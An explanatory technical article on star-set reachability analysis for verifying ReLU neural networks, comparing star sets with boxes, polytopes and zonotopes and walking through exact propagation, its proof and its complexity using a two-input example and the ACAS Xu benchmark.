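# Star sets in neural network verification: how they work, why their bounds are tighter, and what makes them fast or slow

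## The verification problem and why computed bounds are too loose

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set, not just on the inputs that were tested. The set is usually infinite. It might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a tiny amount per pixel, or every position and heading from which one aircraft might approach another. One family of verifiers pushes the whole set through the network, layer by layer, and then inspects the region that comes out. These verifiers need a way to describe regions, and the choice matters a great deal. One option is a star set, which consists of a centre, a list of directions, and linear limits on how far one may move along them. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) applied star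 sets to neural networks. Their appeal is easiest to see by looking at how a simpler description, a separate lower and upper bound for each neuron, fails.

### Networks, input sets and properties

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector z, computes Wz + b with a fixed weight matrix W and bias vector b, and applies an activation function to every component of the result, though the last layer often omits the activation function. The activation function here is ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Everything is linear except for the kink at zero, so the network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet along creases. According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), the number of pieces grows exponentially with the size and number of the layers.

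A verification problem consists of a network f, an input set X and a requirement on the outputs. The reachable set is the set of all outputs f(x) for x in X. The requirement is usually a set of linear inequalities on the outputs, and the outputs that violate it form the unsafe region. The network is safe exactly when the reachable set and the unsafe region do not intersect.

Many useful requirements fit this form. For an image classifier, X might contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most ε, and the requirement might be that the correct label keeps the highest score. This gives one inequality per wrong label: the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score must be positive. The classifier fails the requirement if any inequality fails, so a verifier can check them one at a time.

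### What samples cannot prove

Running the network on many inputs from X can disprove the property with a single bad output, but no number of good outputs can prove it, because the network may violate the property somewhere between the points tested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Spread over an even grid with five inputs, 1.5 million points would cover only about 17 values per input.

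A cleverer search than a grid can also miss violations. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at chosen points while resisting the usual gradient-based search for errors. They then discarded every case in which a stronger search still found a violation, which left 206 planted violations that neither search had found.

Those networks are contrived, and search does rather well on ordinary ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an entrant called SobolBox, which samples the network, optimises from the most promising points, and declares the property true if the extremes it finds stay within the limits. It answered 157 of the 186 instances in the collision-avoidance benchmark without a penalty, though the organisers penalised two of its answers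 on image-generating networks. Its developer calls its "holds" verdicts high-confidence but unsound, which seems right because sampling approximates the reachable set from the inside, and a violation can always lie in the part it has not reached.

A verifier can prove a network safe by computing an over-approximation, which is a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly points that the network never outputs. If this larger set avoids the unsafe region, so does every output of the network, and one finite computation has covered infinitely many inputs. If the larger set overlaps the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of points that the network never outputs.

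A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every property, with no "unknown" answers. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, so a sound verifier is useful only to the extent that it proves true properties. Conservatism, the part of the over-approximation that lies outside the true reachable set, limits how many it can prove. This excess is harmless unless it overlaps the unsafe region, in which case the verifier fails to prove a true property.

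Katz and colleagues proved that even simple questions of this kind about ReLU networks are NP-complete, by encoding arbitrary logical formulas as networks. Unless P = NP, every complete method must therefore take more than polynomial time on some networks. The usual alternative is over-approximation, which is faster but leaves some questions unanswered.

Soundness in this sense is a property of the algorithm, and a program that implements it can still be unsound. Zhou and colleagues used their planted violations to expose bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Rounding errors can also make a verifier unsound. Katz and colleagues ran their verifier in floating-point arithmetic for speed and checked the accumulated error, but they say these checks do not guarantee soundness. Most results reported as "proved" in the experimental literature therefore assume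 that neither rounding nor undiscovered bugs affected them.

### A two-input example

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show where conservatism comes from. The inputs x1 and x2 each range over [-1, 1]. The hidden neurons and the output are

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)

y = h1 + h2

The true range of y follows from the signs of the two sums. When both are positive, x2 cancels and y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. When only one is positive, y equals that sum, which is also at most 2. When neither is positive, y = 0. So the reachable set is [0, 2], and y equals 2 along the whole edge x1 = 1.

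Now for the same calculation with interval arithmetic, the simplest way to compute an over-approximation. It carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, which together form a box. To bound a weighted sum from above, take the upper bound of each term with a positive weight and the lower bound of each term with a negative weight; for the lower bound, do the reverse. ReLU never decreases, so it can act on the two bounds directly. In the example:

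- x1 + x2 lies in [-2, 2], and so does x1 - x2.
- After ReLU, h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 2].
- Their sum y lies in [0, 4].

The computed range, [0, 4], is twice as wide as the true one. The property "y is at most 2.5" holds because y never exceeds 2, but the computed range overlaps the unsafe region y > 2.5, so a verifier that relies on the box has to return "unknown". The same happens for every limit from 2 up to, but not including, 4.

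Each step of that calculation gave the tightest bounds possible from the bounds it started with. Neurons h1 and h2 can each reach 2, but never on the same input, because h1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and h2 = 2 requires x2 = -1. A box stores only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, not how the neurons vary together, so the final addition combines the maximum of h1 with the maximum of h2, as if the two neurons could receive different inputs.

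In the plane of h1 and h2, the box is the square with corners (0, 0) and (2, 2). The pairs that the network can produce fill only the triangle below the line h1 + h2 = 2, which is half of the square. All of the error in this example comes from the linear step before ReLU. The possible pairs of sums form a diamond, and the box replaces it with a square of twice the area. ReLU then adds no further error.

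Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, call this the dependency problem. Their smallest example has no ReLU. For x in [0, 1], computing intervals for 2x and -x separately and adding them gives [-1, 2], although the sum is simply x and stays in [0, 1]. In a slightly larger example, a toy steering network has a true output range of [6, 16], but interval arithmetic gives [0, 22], so it cannot prove the true property that the steering angle is below 20.

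One remedy from Wang and colleagues is to propagate formulas instead of numbers. In the steering network, both hidden neurons always receive positive inputs, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the formulas combine to give exactly [6, 16]. But a neuron is unstable if its input can be negative or positive over the set considered. No single linear formula describes an unstable neuron's output, so the method goes back to plain numbers there. Both hidden neurons in the two-input example are unstable, so the method would still give [0, 4].

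Their other remedy is to cut the input set into pieces and bound each piece separately. How much this helps depends on which input is cut. Halving the range of x1 gains nothing here, because on the half with x1 in [0, 1] both sums can still reach 2. Slicing x2 does help: a slice of width w gives the bound y ≤ 2 + w, so four slices of width 0.5 are just enough to prove that y is at most 2.5. For this reason, Wang and colleagues use gradients to pick the input with the most influence on the output. However, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs cut. Four slices in each of five inputs make 1,024 boxes, and four slices for each of the 784 pixels of a small image would make about 10 to the power 472.

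The bounds get looser with depth because each layer starts from the previous layer's loose box. Tran and colleagues warn that this error accumulates quickly. Errors can also accumulate when a network controls a physical system and its outputs affect its next inputs. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes how errors in early methods of this kind compounded from step to step, which specialists call the wrapping effect.

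### Linear programs

The alternative to cutting is to describe the region better. For the two-input example, adding the inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2 would be enough. But when a constraint ties several variables together, the interval rule no longer gives the region's bounds. Finding them requires solving a linear program (LP), which maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints.

The LP "maximise h1 + h2, subject to 0 ≤ h1 ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ h2 ≤ 2" has the answer 4, at the corner (2, 2). Interval arithmetic gives the same answer, because when the constraints treat each variable separately, each can go to its own best bound and no solver is necessary. Adding the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2 lowers the answer to 2, which proves the property. The answer to an LP is exact for the region described (up to rounding), so any remaining looseness comes from the description. A verifier that works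 this way may have to solve two LPs for each neuron, one for the lower bound and one for the upper, and it also needs an automatic way to find inequalities like h1 + h2 ≤ 2.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case of the field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified avionics. They explored a prototype that replaces the table with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Katz and colleagues describe each network as having five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total produce scores for "clear of conflict", weak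 left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system advises the option with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues defined ten properties, each of which sets ranges for the inputs and a condition on the scores. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second while the drone flies at 1,145 or more. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the intruder is straight ahead and closing in, so its unsafe region consists of the outputs where that score is no greater than any of the other four. Property 2, which says that "clear of conflict" never has the highest, and therefore worst, score for a distant, slow intruder, failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable. The usual benchmark checks the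 first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 instances. In 2017, some instances ran for days. Ladner and colleagues report that by 2026 three verifiers could settle every instance within a limit of 116 seconds each, with 139 properties proved and 47 refuted.

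## How a star set describes a region, and how it differs from polytopes, zonotopes and boxes

A star set keeps what the box in the two-input example lost, namely how the neurons vary together, by expressing every neuron in terms of the same coefficients. It consists of all the points

c + Vα, where α satisfies Cα ≤ d

Here c is a point called the centre. The columns of the matrix V are the direction vectors v1, ..., vm, which the literature calls basis vectors or generators. The predicate variables α1, ..., αm set how far to move along each direction. Each row of Cα ≤ d is a linear inequality on these variables, and together the rows form the predicate. A point belongs to the star set if it equals c + Vα for some α that satisfies the predicate. Despite its name, the centre need not lie in the middle of the set, or even inside it, because the predicate may rule out α = 0.

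In the example, the input square has x1 and x2 each in [-1, 1]. Its star set has centre (0, 0), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a predicate of four inequalities: α1 ≤ 1, -α1 ≤ 1, α2 ≤ 1 and -α2 ≤ 1. At this stage α1 equals x1 and α2 equals x2.

### From linear systems to neural networks

Star sets in this sense come from the study of physical systems that obey linear differential equations, where the goal is to find every state a system can reach from a set of starting states. Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016) introduced them in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems* to reduce the number of simulations needed. An older approach simulated the system from every corner of the starting region, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. In a linear system, however, the effects of separate changes to the starting state add up,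 so n + 1 simulations are enough for n variables, one from the centre and one from the tip of each direction vector. Subtracting the central run from each of the others gives the new directions, and the predicate stays the same.

The original paper's example is a car with a constant acceleration of 2 that starts near position 3 at a speed near 3. After two time units, the central run is at position 13 with speed 7. A car that started one unit further along is still one unit ahead, while a car that started one unit faster is still one unit faster and now two units ahead. These two differences are the new direction vectors, and they are the same whether the starting states fill a square or a disc, because only the predicate depends on the shape. In the original definition, the predicate could be any condition, so a star set could have curved sides or even be non-convex.

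Neural network verifiers use the version of star sets that Bak and Duggirala defined in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs* (2017). They restricted the predicate to linear inequalities so that LP solvers could handle it. They also dropped the rule that a star set in n dimensions may have at most n directions, because their systems receive outside inputs at every time step and each step adds directions. Tran and colleagues adopted this definition in 2019. It carries over easily from linear systems to networks because the linear part of a layer, like a linear system over a fixed period, applies one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) to every point. Networks also need the extra directions. For example, a classifier with 784 pixels and ten output scores can end up with 784 directions in a ten-dimensional space.

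Notation varies a little between papers. *Simulation-Based Reachability Analysis for High-Index Large Linear Differential Algebraic Equations* (2018) has no separate centre and writes every point as Vα. Putting the centre in the first column of V and fixing α1 at 1 gives the usual form.

### Operations on a star set

Applying y = Wx + b to a point of the star set gives

W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α

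This is also a star set, with centre Wc + b and directions WV. The predicate is unchanged because it constrains only α. W need not be square or invertible, and the result contains no extra points.

The first layer of the two-input example computes z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2, so W has the rows (1, 1) and (1, -1), and b is zero. V was the identity matrix, so the new V is simply W:

z1 = α1 + α2

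z2 = α1 - α2

with α1 and α2 still in [-1, 1]. These points form exactly the diamond that the box enlarged to a square. Adding the two lines gives z1 + z2 = 2·α1, which is at most 2, whereas interval arithmetic gives 4.

Next, suppose that only the part of the set with h·x ≤ g is of interest, where h is a fixed row of numbers. This condition describes a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. Substituting c + Vα for x turns it into

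(hV)α ≤ g - h·c

which is one more linear inequality on α. The centre and the directions do not change. To keep the half of the diamond with z1 ≥ 0, a verifier adds -α1 - α2 ≤ 0 to the predicate, and the result is again exact. The exact star method makes cuts of this kind at unstable neurons.

A star set is empty exactly when no α satisfies its predicate, and an LP solver can decide that. To check for unsafe outputs, a verifier adds the inequalities of the unsafe region to the predicate and tests whether the resulting set is empty. In the diamond, the condition z1 + z2 ≥ 2.5 becomes 2·α1 ≥ 2.5, which contradicts α1 ≤ 1, so no point of the diamond satisfies it.

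If the solver finds a suitable α, substituting the same α into the input star set gives an input that leads to the unsafe output. Bak and Duggirala construct their counterexamples this way. This works as long as every step was exact. After an over-approximation, the α may belong to a point that the network never outputs.

Finding the range of one coordinate takes two LPs, which minimise and maximise c_i + (row i of V)·α subject to Cα ≤ d. For the diamond, they return [-2, 2] for both neurons. If the verifier first adds the constraint z1 ≥ 1 to the diamond, the range of z2 shrinks to [-1, 1], although that constraint does not involve z2.

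### Why polytopes are expensive

A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities, or equivalently the convex hull of finitely many points. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017), which appeared two years before the star-set paper, propagates polytopes through networks as lists of inequalities Ax ≤ b. Cutting such a polytope is as easy as cutting a star set, because it only adds one inequality, but applying an affine map to it is difficult.

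When W is invertible, one can solve y = Wx + b for x and substitute the result into the inequalities. But most weight matrices are not square and so have no inverse. An ACAS Xu network, for example, goes from 5 inputs to 50 neurons in its first layer and from 50 neurons to 5 scores in its last. Even when a layer's weight matrix is invertible, setting a negative neuron to zero is an affine map whose matrix is diagonal with a zero on the diagonal, and that matrix has no inverse.

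Without an inverse, the old variables must be eliminated. The sum y = x1 + x2 over the input square illustrates the textbook method. Replacing x1 with y - x2 leaves four conditions on x2: it must be at least y - 1 and -1, and at most y + 1 and 1. A suitable x2 exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound. Of the four resulting pairs, two are trivial and the other two restrict y to [-2, 2]. Four pairs are easy to handle, but 50 lower bounds and 50 upper bounds would make 2,500, and the procedure must then be repeated for the next variable. Many of the new inequalities are redundant, but identifying them also takes computation.

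The alternative is to convert the inequalities into a list of corners, multiply each corner by W, and convert the result back into inequalities, as Liu and colleagues do in the code that accompanies their survey. The starting box for the five inputs of ACAS Xu has only 32 corners, but a box over 784 pixels has 2^784, or about 10^236. As a star set, the same box needs 784 directions and 1,568 constraints, two for each pixel.

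A better elimination algorithm would not solve this, because the resulting list of inequalities can be enormous. For example, suppose a single linear layer maps the 784-pixel box to ten scores. Each pair of opposite faces of the resulting region is parallel to nine of the 784 directions, and for typical weights every choice of nine gives such a pair. The region therefore has about 6 × 10²⁰ faces, and describing it with inequalities takes one per face. The star set for the same region still has 784 directions and 1,568 constraints.

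This is possible because a star set keeps the inequalities on α and the map from α to the outputs, without ever computing inequalities on the outputs themselves. The extra work comes later, when the region is queried. Checking whether a point lies in a polytope only requires plugging the point into the inequalities, whereas the same check for a star set generally takes an LP. This is a good trade for verification, since a verifier applies many affine maps and then checks rather specific properties of the result.

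Xiang and colleagues tested their polytope method on a random network with 3 inputs, 7 hidden layers of 7 neurons and 2 outputs. The reachable set consisted of 1,250 polytopes and took 1,238 seconds to compute, or 705 seconds on four cores. Part of that time is due to the number of pieces, which comes from splitting at ReLU neurons, and an exact method based on star sets has to split as well. Star sets reduce the work per piece, and Tran and colleagues report a resulting speedup of more than 70 times on ACAS Xu.

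### Star sets are no tighter than polytopes

Any polytope Ax ≤ b is also a star set whose centre is the origin, whose directions are the coordinate axes, and whose predicate is Aα ≤ b. Conversely, when a star set's linear predicate is bounded, the allowed values of α form a polytope, and an affine map turns a polytope into a polytope. So polytopes and bounded star sets with linear constraints describe exactly the same regions.

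The advantage over polytopes is therefore purely computational. A verifier that carried out the same steps with polytopes would compute the same sets and prove the same properties, provided it finished. When papers report that star sets are less conservative, they are comparing them with a more restrictive representation than a general polytope, such as a box or a zonotope. Like a polytope, a single star set can never represent a non-convex region exactly. The reachable set of a ReLU network is often non-convex, so an exact method needs several star sets, and a method that keeps just one is usually somewhat conservative.

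### Boxes and zonotopes as special cases

A zonotope is a star set whose coefficients each range independently over [-1, 1]. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) allow any interval for each coefficient, but this describes the same regions, because one can rescale the directions and shift the centre to compensate. A box is a zonotope whose directions each run along a different coordinate axis, with a length equal to half the box's width along that axis.

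The diamond in the example is a zonotope, since the affine layer did not change the constraints -1 ≤ α1 ≤ 1 and -1 ≤ α2 ≤ 1. Star sets have no advantage over zonotopes until the first cut. Keeping the part with z1 ≥ 0 leaves a triangle with corners (0, 2), (2, 0) and (0, -2). A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, because whenever it allows α it also allows -α, and no triangle has this symmetry. A star set represents the triangle with one extra constraint. A zonotope method has to keep the whole diamond or enclose the triangle in another zonotope, and both include points that the cut removes.

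However, zonotopes need no LP solver to find ranges. Because each coefficient can be set to its best value independently of the others, the range of coordinate i is c_i plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in row i of V. For z1 this gives 0 ± (1 + 1), or [-2, 2]. Teuber and colleagues say that optimising over star sets takes much more computation than evaluating this formula. Verifiers often use the formula for a quick first estimate and solve LPs where that estimate is too loose.

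### Constrained zonotopes

Control engineers use constrained zonotopes, which describe the same regions as bounded star sets. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Set Convergence for Piecewise Affine Systems*, define a constrained zonotope as a zonotope whose coefficients must also satisfy a set of linear equations. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, trace this form to 2016 and use a later variant for neural networks, with inequalities instead of equations.

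The inequality variant is a star set as it stands, because the limits -1 and 1 are themselves linear inequalities. To go the other way, one finds the range of each predicate variable and rescales it to [-1, 1]. The equation variant takes slightly more work. An equation is a pair of opposite inequalities, so every constrained zonotope of this kind is a star set. In the other direction, each inequality becomes an equation with the help of one new coefficient. The cut α1 + α2 ≥ 0 from the example becomes

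α1 + α2 = 1 + α3, with α3 in [-1, 1]

The right-hand side can take any value from 0 to 2, which is exactly the range the cut allows. The new coefficient has a zero direction vector, so it does not move any point. Both variants can therefore represent every bounded polytope, but the equation variant uses more coefficients.

Constrained zonotopes and star sets are therefore often equivalent, so results about one, including running times, often apply to the other. Debbas and colleagues bounded how far a low-precision copy of an ACAS Xu network can deviate from the original. Their method was about 300 times as fast, on average, as an existing method when it used plain zonotopes. With constrained zonotopes, which need LPs, it was roughly three to five times as fast as the existing method at the two smallest input ranges. These averages cover different settings, so their ratio gives only a rough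 idea of how much the LPs slow the method down.

The operations compare as follows. Constrained zonotopes belong in the same row as star sets.

| Representation | Affine map | Cut by a half-space | Range of one coordinate | Emptiness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Cheap, but over-approximates in general | Cheap, but over-approximates unless the cut limits a single coordinate | Exact, already stored | Comparison of the bounds |
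| Zonotope | Exact, one matrix product | Usually not a zonotope, so needs an enclosure | Exact, by formula | Never empty |
| Polytope as inequalities | Exact, cheap if W is invertible, otherwise exponential in the worst case | Exact, one more inequality | Exact, two LPs | One LP |
| Polytope as corners | Exact, one product per corner | Exact, but needs new corners where the cut crosses edges | Exact, one pass over all corners | Immediate |
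| Star set | Exact, one matrix product | Exact, one more constraint | Exact, two LPs | One LP |

The row for corners looks better than it is, because the number of corners can be exponential before the first operation.

### Images, video, graphs and uncertain weights

The centre c and the columns of V can be images instead of lists of numbers. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) defines an ImageStar, which has an anchor image in place of the centre and generator images in place of the directions. The paper's smallest example is a 4 × 4 grey image in which one pixel may change by up to 2 in either direction. The anchor is the original image, the only generator is an image with a 1 at that pixel and zeros elsewhere, and the predicate is -2 ≤ α ≤ 2.

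A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image, computes a weighted sum at each position and adds a bias. This is an affine map, so the earlier rule applies. The verifier runs the full convolution on the anchor, runs it without the bias on each generator, and leaves the predicate unchanged. Average pooling, batch normalisation and fully connected layers work the same way. Max pooling needs different treatment because it keeps the largest value in each patch, which is not an affine operation. In the example, the variable pixel is 4 + α and its largest neighbour is 3, so the variable pixel is the largest only when α ≥ -1, and the exact result is two ImageStars.

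Mathematically, an ImageStar is an ordinary star set with the pixels arranged in a grid. This lets a verifier use the network's own convolution routine without writing the layer out as a matrix. For the first layer of VGG16, one of the image classifiers in the paper's experiments, that matrix would have about 480 billion entries, nearly all zero, while the layer itself has 1,728 weights plus biases. Finding the range of every pixel is still slow, however. The paper estimates that it would take about 10 hours for a 224 × 224 × 32 ImageStar, at 0.01 seconds per LP.

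In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a general template for their verification tool. Each star set has an anchor, a list of generators and linear constraints on the coefficients, and the anchor and generators can be arrays of any shape. Using vectors gives ordinary star sets, and using images gives ImageStars. VolumeStar uses videos or three-dimensional scans, so one generator can describe a change that spans several frames. GraphStar is for networks that operate on graphs, such as models of a power grid. It stores the graph's connections alongside the uncertain values at its nodes and edges. All of these share the same propagation code, and a new type of data mainly requires rules for its particular layers.

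ModelStar departs furthest from the original use, because its generators describe uncertainty in the weights, such as from rounding them to fewer bits. A layer's weights are W + β1·E1 + β2·E2 + ..., where each E is a fixed pattern of change and each β is an unknown coefficient. For one fixed input vector x, the layer computes Wx + β1·(E1x) + β2·(E2x) + ..., plus the bias. The possible outputs form a star set with directions E1x, E2x and so on, so the result for that layer is exact. If the input also varies, x is c + Vα, and the product contains terms such as β1·α1, which no star set can represent exactly. The same happens when the weights of several layers vary, and ModelStar then has to over-approximate.

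Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on 100 images of handwritten digits, where every weight in one layer could vary by 0.2% of the layer's weight range, about the rounding error of 8-bit weights. ModelStar proved that 69 of the classifications could not change, while an earlier method proved this for 13. Wide layers limit the approach because each uncertain weight can add a coefficient, which makes the linear programs in later layers larger.

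## Exact propagation by splitting the set at each ReLU

Affine maps and half-space cuts turn a star set into another star set without error, so only ReLU still needs a rule. Because ReLU is linear on each side of zero, the exact star method splits the set wherever a neuron's input changes sign and treats the two parts separately.

Tran and colleagues process one layer as follows:

1. Multiply the centre and the directions by the layer's weight matrix, and add the bias to the centre.
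2. Find the range of each neuron's input x_i over the star set, which can take two LPs per neuron.
3. If the range has no negative values, leave coordinate i alone. If it has no positive values, set coordinate i to zero.
4. If the neuron is unstable, make two copies of the star set. Add x_i ≥ 0 to the predicate of one copy. Add x_i ≤ 0 to the predicate of the other, and set its coordinate i to zero.
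5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next neuron on every star set produced so far. After the last neuron, pass all the star sets to the next layer.

Setting coordinate i to zero means replacing entry i of the centre and row i of V with zeros. verivital's *Star Set Reachability*, the online documentation for Tran and colleagues' tool NNV, describes setting a column of V to zero instead. That must be a slip, because zeroing a column would remove one predicate variable's effect on every neuron.

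The two copies overlap where x_i is zero, which is harmless because ReLU outputs zero there in both copies. A copy can also be empty, because step 2 computes the ranges before the layer's first cut, and an earlier cut may already have ruled out one sign of x_i. An LP can detect an empty copy, which the verifier then drops.

### The two-input example

After the first affine layer, the star set is the diamond z1 = α1 + α2, z2 = α1 - α2, with α1 and α2 in [-1, 1]. Both neurons are unstable. The method first cuts the diamond at z1 = 0, which gives two triangles. In the triangle where z1 is negative, the ReLU changes the first row of V from (1, 1) to (0, 0). The second row stays (1, -1), and V doesn't change in the other triangle. z2 still ranges over [-2, 2] in both triangles, so the method cuts each of them again at z2 = 0. The output layer then adds the ReLU outputs h1 and h2.

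| Active neurons | Allowed α, within the square | h1 | h2 | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | -α1 ≤ α2 ≤ α1 | α1 + α2 | α1 - α2 | 2·α1 | [0, 2] |
| Only h1 | -α2 ≤ α1 ≤ α2 | α1 + α2 | 0 | α1 + α2 | [0, 2] |
| Only h2 | α2 ≤ α1 ≤ -α2 | 0 | α1 - α2 | α1 - α2 | [0, 2] |
| Neither | α1 ≤ α2 ≤ -α1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The union of the four ranges is [0, 2], exactly the true range, so the verifier can now prove that y is at most 2.5.

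The two diagonals of the input square divide it into four triangles, one for each predicate. In the plane of h1 and h2, the star set with both neurons active fills the whole reachable triangle. The other three star sets are two of that triangle's edges and a corner, so they add no new outputs, even though their predicates cover three quarters of the input square.

### Why the union is the reachable set

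Let the input star set have centre c, directions V and predicate P. The proof shows that two statements remain true after every step:

- Every α that satisfies P also satisfies the predicate of at least one current star set, and no current star set allows any other α.
- If α satisfies the predicate of a star set with centre c′ and directions V′, then c′ + V′α is exactly what the network has computed so far from the input c + Vα.

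Teuber and colleagues define exact propagation through a network by these two conditions. Both hold trivially at the start. For an affine layer, the method leaves the predicates unchanged and applies the layer's map to c′ + V′α, just as the network applies it to its current values. When the method splits the set at a ReLU, every α satisfies x_i ≥ 0 or x_i ≤ 0, so none is lost. On each part, the method does what ReLU does, leaving x_i unchanged where x_i ≥ 0 and setting it to zero where x_i ≤ 0.

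For any input c + Vα in the input set, α satisfies the constraints of some final star set, so that star set contains the network's output for that input. Conversely, any point c′ + V′α in a final star set is the network's output for the input c + Vα. The union of the final star sets is therefore exactly the set of outputs the network can produce from the input set. The method is sound and complete, since it also always finishes: the network has finitely many neurons, and each one at most doubles the number of star sets.

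The argument works for any activation function made of finitely many linear pieces. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) covers several cases besides ReLU. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative inputs by a small constant γ instead of zeroing them, so on the negative side of the split the verifier multiplies entry i of the centre and row i of V by γ.

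The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding errors can do the most damage in the emptiness test. If an LP solver wrongly classifies a star set as empty, the verifier discards outputs the network can produce and may then "prove" a false property. Teuber and colleagues, who compare two networks by sending star sets through both, warn that solvers tend to be unreliable when the feasible region is very small. Two nearly identical networks produce many such regions because their neurons cut the set in almost the same places. Their program therefore drops a branch only after a solver using exact fractions confirms that it is empty.

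### How many star sets there are

If every neuron splits every star set, a network with N neurons produces 2^N star sets. For an ACAS Xu network, that would be 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

Each star set stays fairly small, however. A cut adds one constraint and no predicate variables, so every star set has the same number of variables as the input star set, regardless of the network's depth. An ACAS Xu star set has five variables. It starts with ten constraints for the input box and can gain at most 300 more, one per neuron. Tran and colleagues show that for a network with N neurons, an input with m variables and p constraints, and an unsafe region with s constraints, the final check requires solving at most 2^N LPs, each with m variables and at most N + p + s constraints.

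Reachability is NP-complete, so any exact algorithm probably takes exponential time in the worst case. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired flaws in the original NP-completeness proofs and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer.

In practice the count is usually far below 2^N, because stable neurons cause no split and many combinations of active and inactive neurons are impossible. Suppose the example had a third hidden neuron with input x1 + x2 + 1. This input ranges over [-1, 3] on the full square, so the neuron is unstable there. But wherever h1 is active, x1 + x2 is at least 0, so the new neuron's input is at least 1 and it is active too. Only the part where h1 is inactive needs another cut, so these two neurons produce three combinations instead of four.

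Geometry limits the combinations more generally. Each neuron in the first hidden layer changes sign along a flat boundary in the input space, a line if there are two inputs and a hyperplane if there are more. By a classical formula, k hyperplanes divide n-dimensional space into at most

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + ... + C(k, n)

regions, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from k. Two lines in the plane give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions, as in the example, but ten lines give at most 56, not 1,024. With five inputs and 50 neurons, the first layer of an ACAS Xu network can produce at most 2,369,936 star sets, whereas 2^50 is about 10^15.

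Boundaries from later layers bend where they cross those of earlier layers, and in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Typical networks seem to stay well below that. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that a network with random weights, n inputs and N ≥ n neurons has on average at most (T·N)^n / n! regions per unit of input volume. The factor T depends on how steep the network's functions are and how concentrated its biases are. The theorem does not guarantee that T stays small as the network trains, so they also trained networks on handwritten digits and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started near N²/2 and changed little during training.

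Without the factor T, the formula gives 300^5 / 120, or about 2 × 10^10, for an ACAS Xu network. This is only a rough guide to a trained network, but the measured counts are of a similar order or lower. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) counted 338,600 final star sets for property 9 and 484,555 for property 2 on one of the networks. For property 7, which covers the whole input space, their program went through hundreds of millions of star sets before it found a violation.

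The exponent in these formulas is the number of inputs, so they are little help for images, which have many. Tran and colleagues tried the exact method on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and only 140 neurons. It proved that the classification of one image could not change if each normalised pixel value moved by up to 0.0058, but ran out of memory for larger changes. On four larger classifiers, it reached the one-hour limit. Bak and colleagues were able to analyse image networks with thousands of neurons when the perturbation was small enough, but they consider enumeration the wrong approach for such networks. For cases that exact analysis can't handle, Tumlin and colleagues added a mode to NNV that samples the network and gives only probabilistic guarantees.

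### From unsafe outputs back to inputs

Every final star set uses the same predicate variables as the input star set, so a single α from its unsafe part is enough to construct a counterexample. Combining the unsafe part's predicate with the original centre c and directions V gives a star set that contains exactly the inputs that follow that final star set's path through the network and end in the unsafe region. The union of these input sets over all final star sets is the complete counterexample set.

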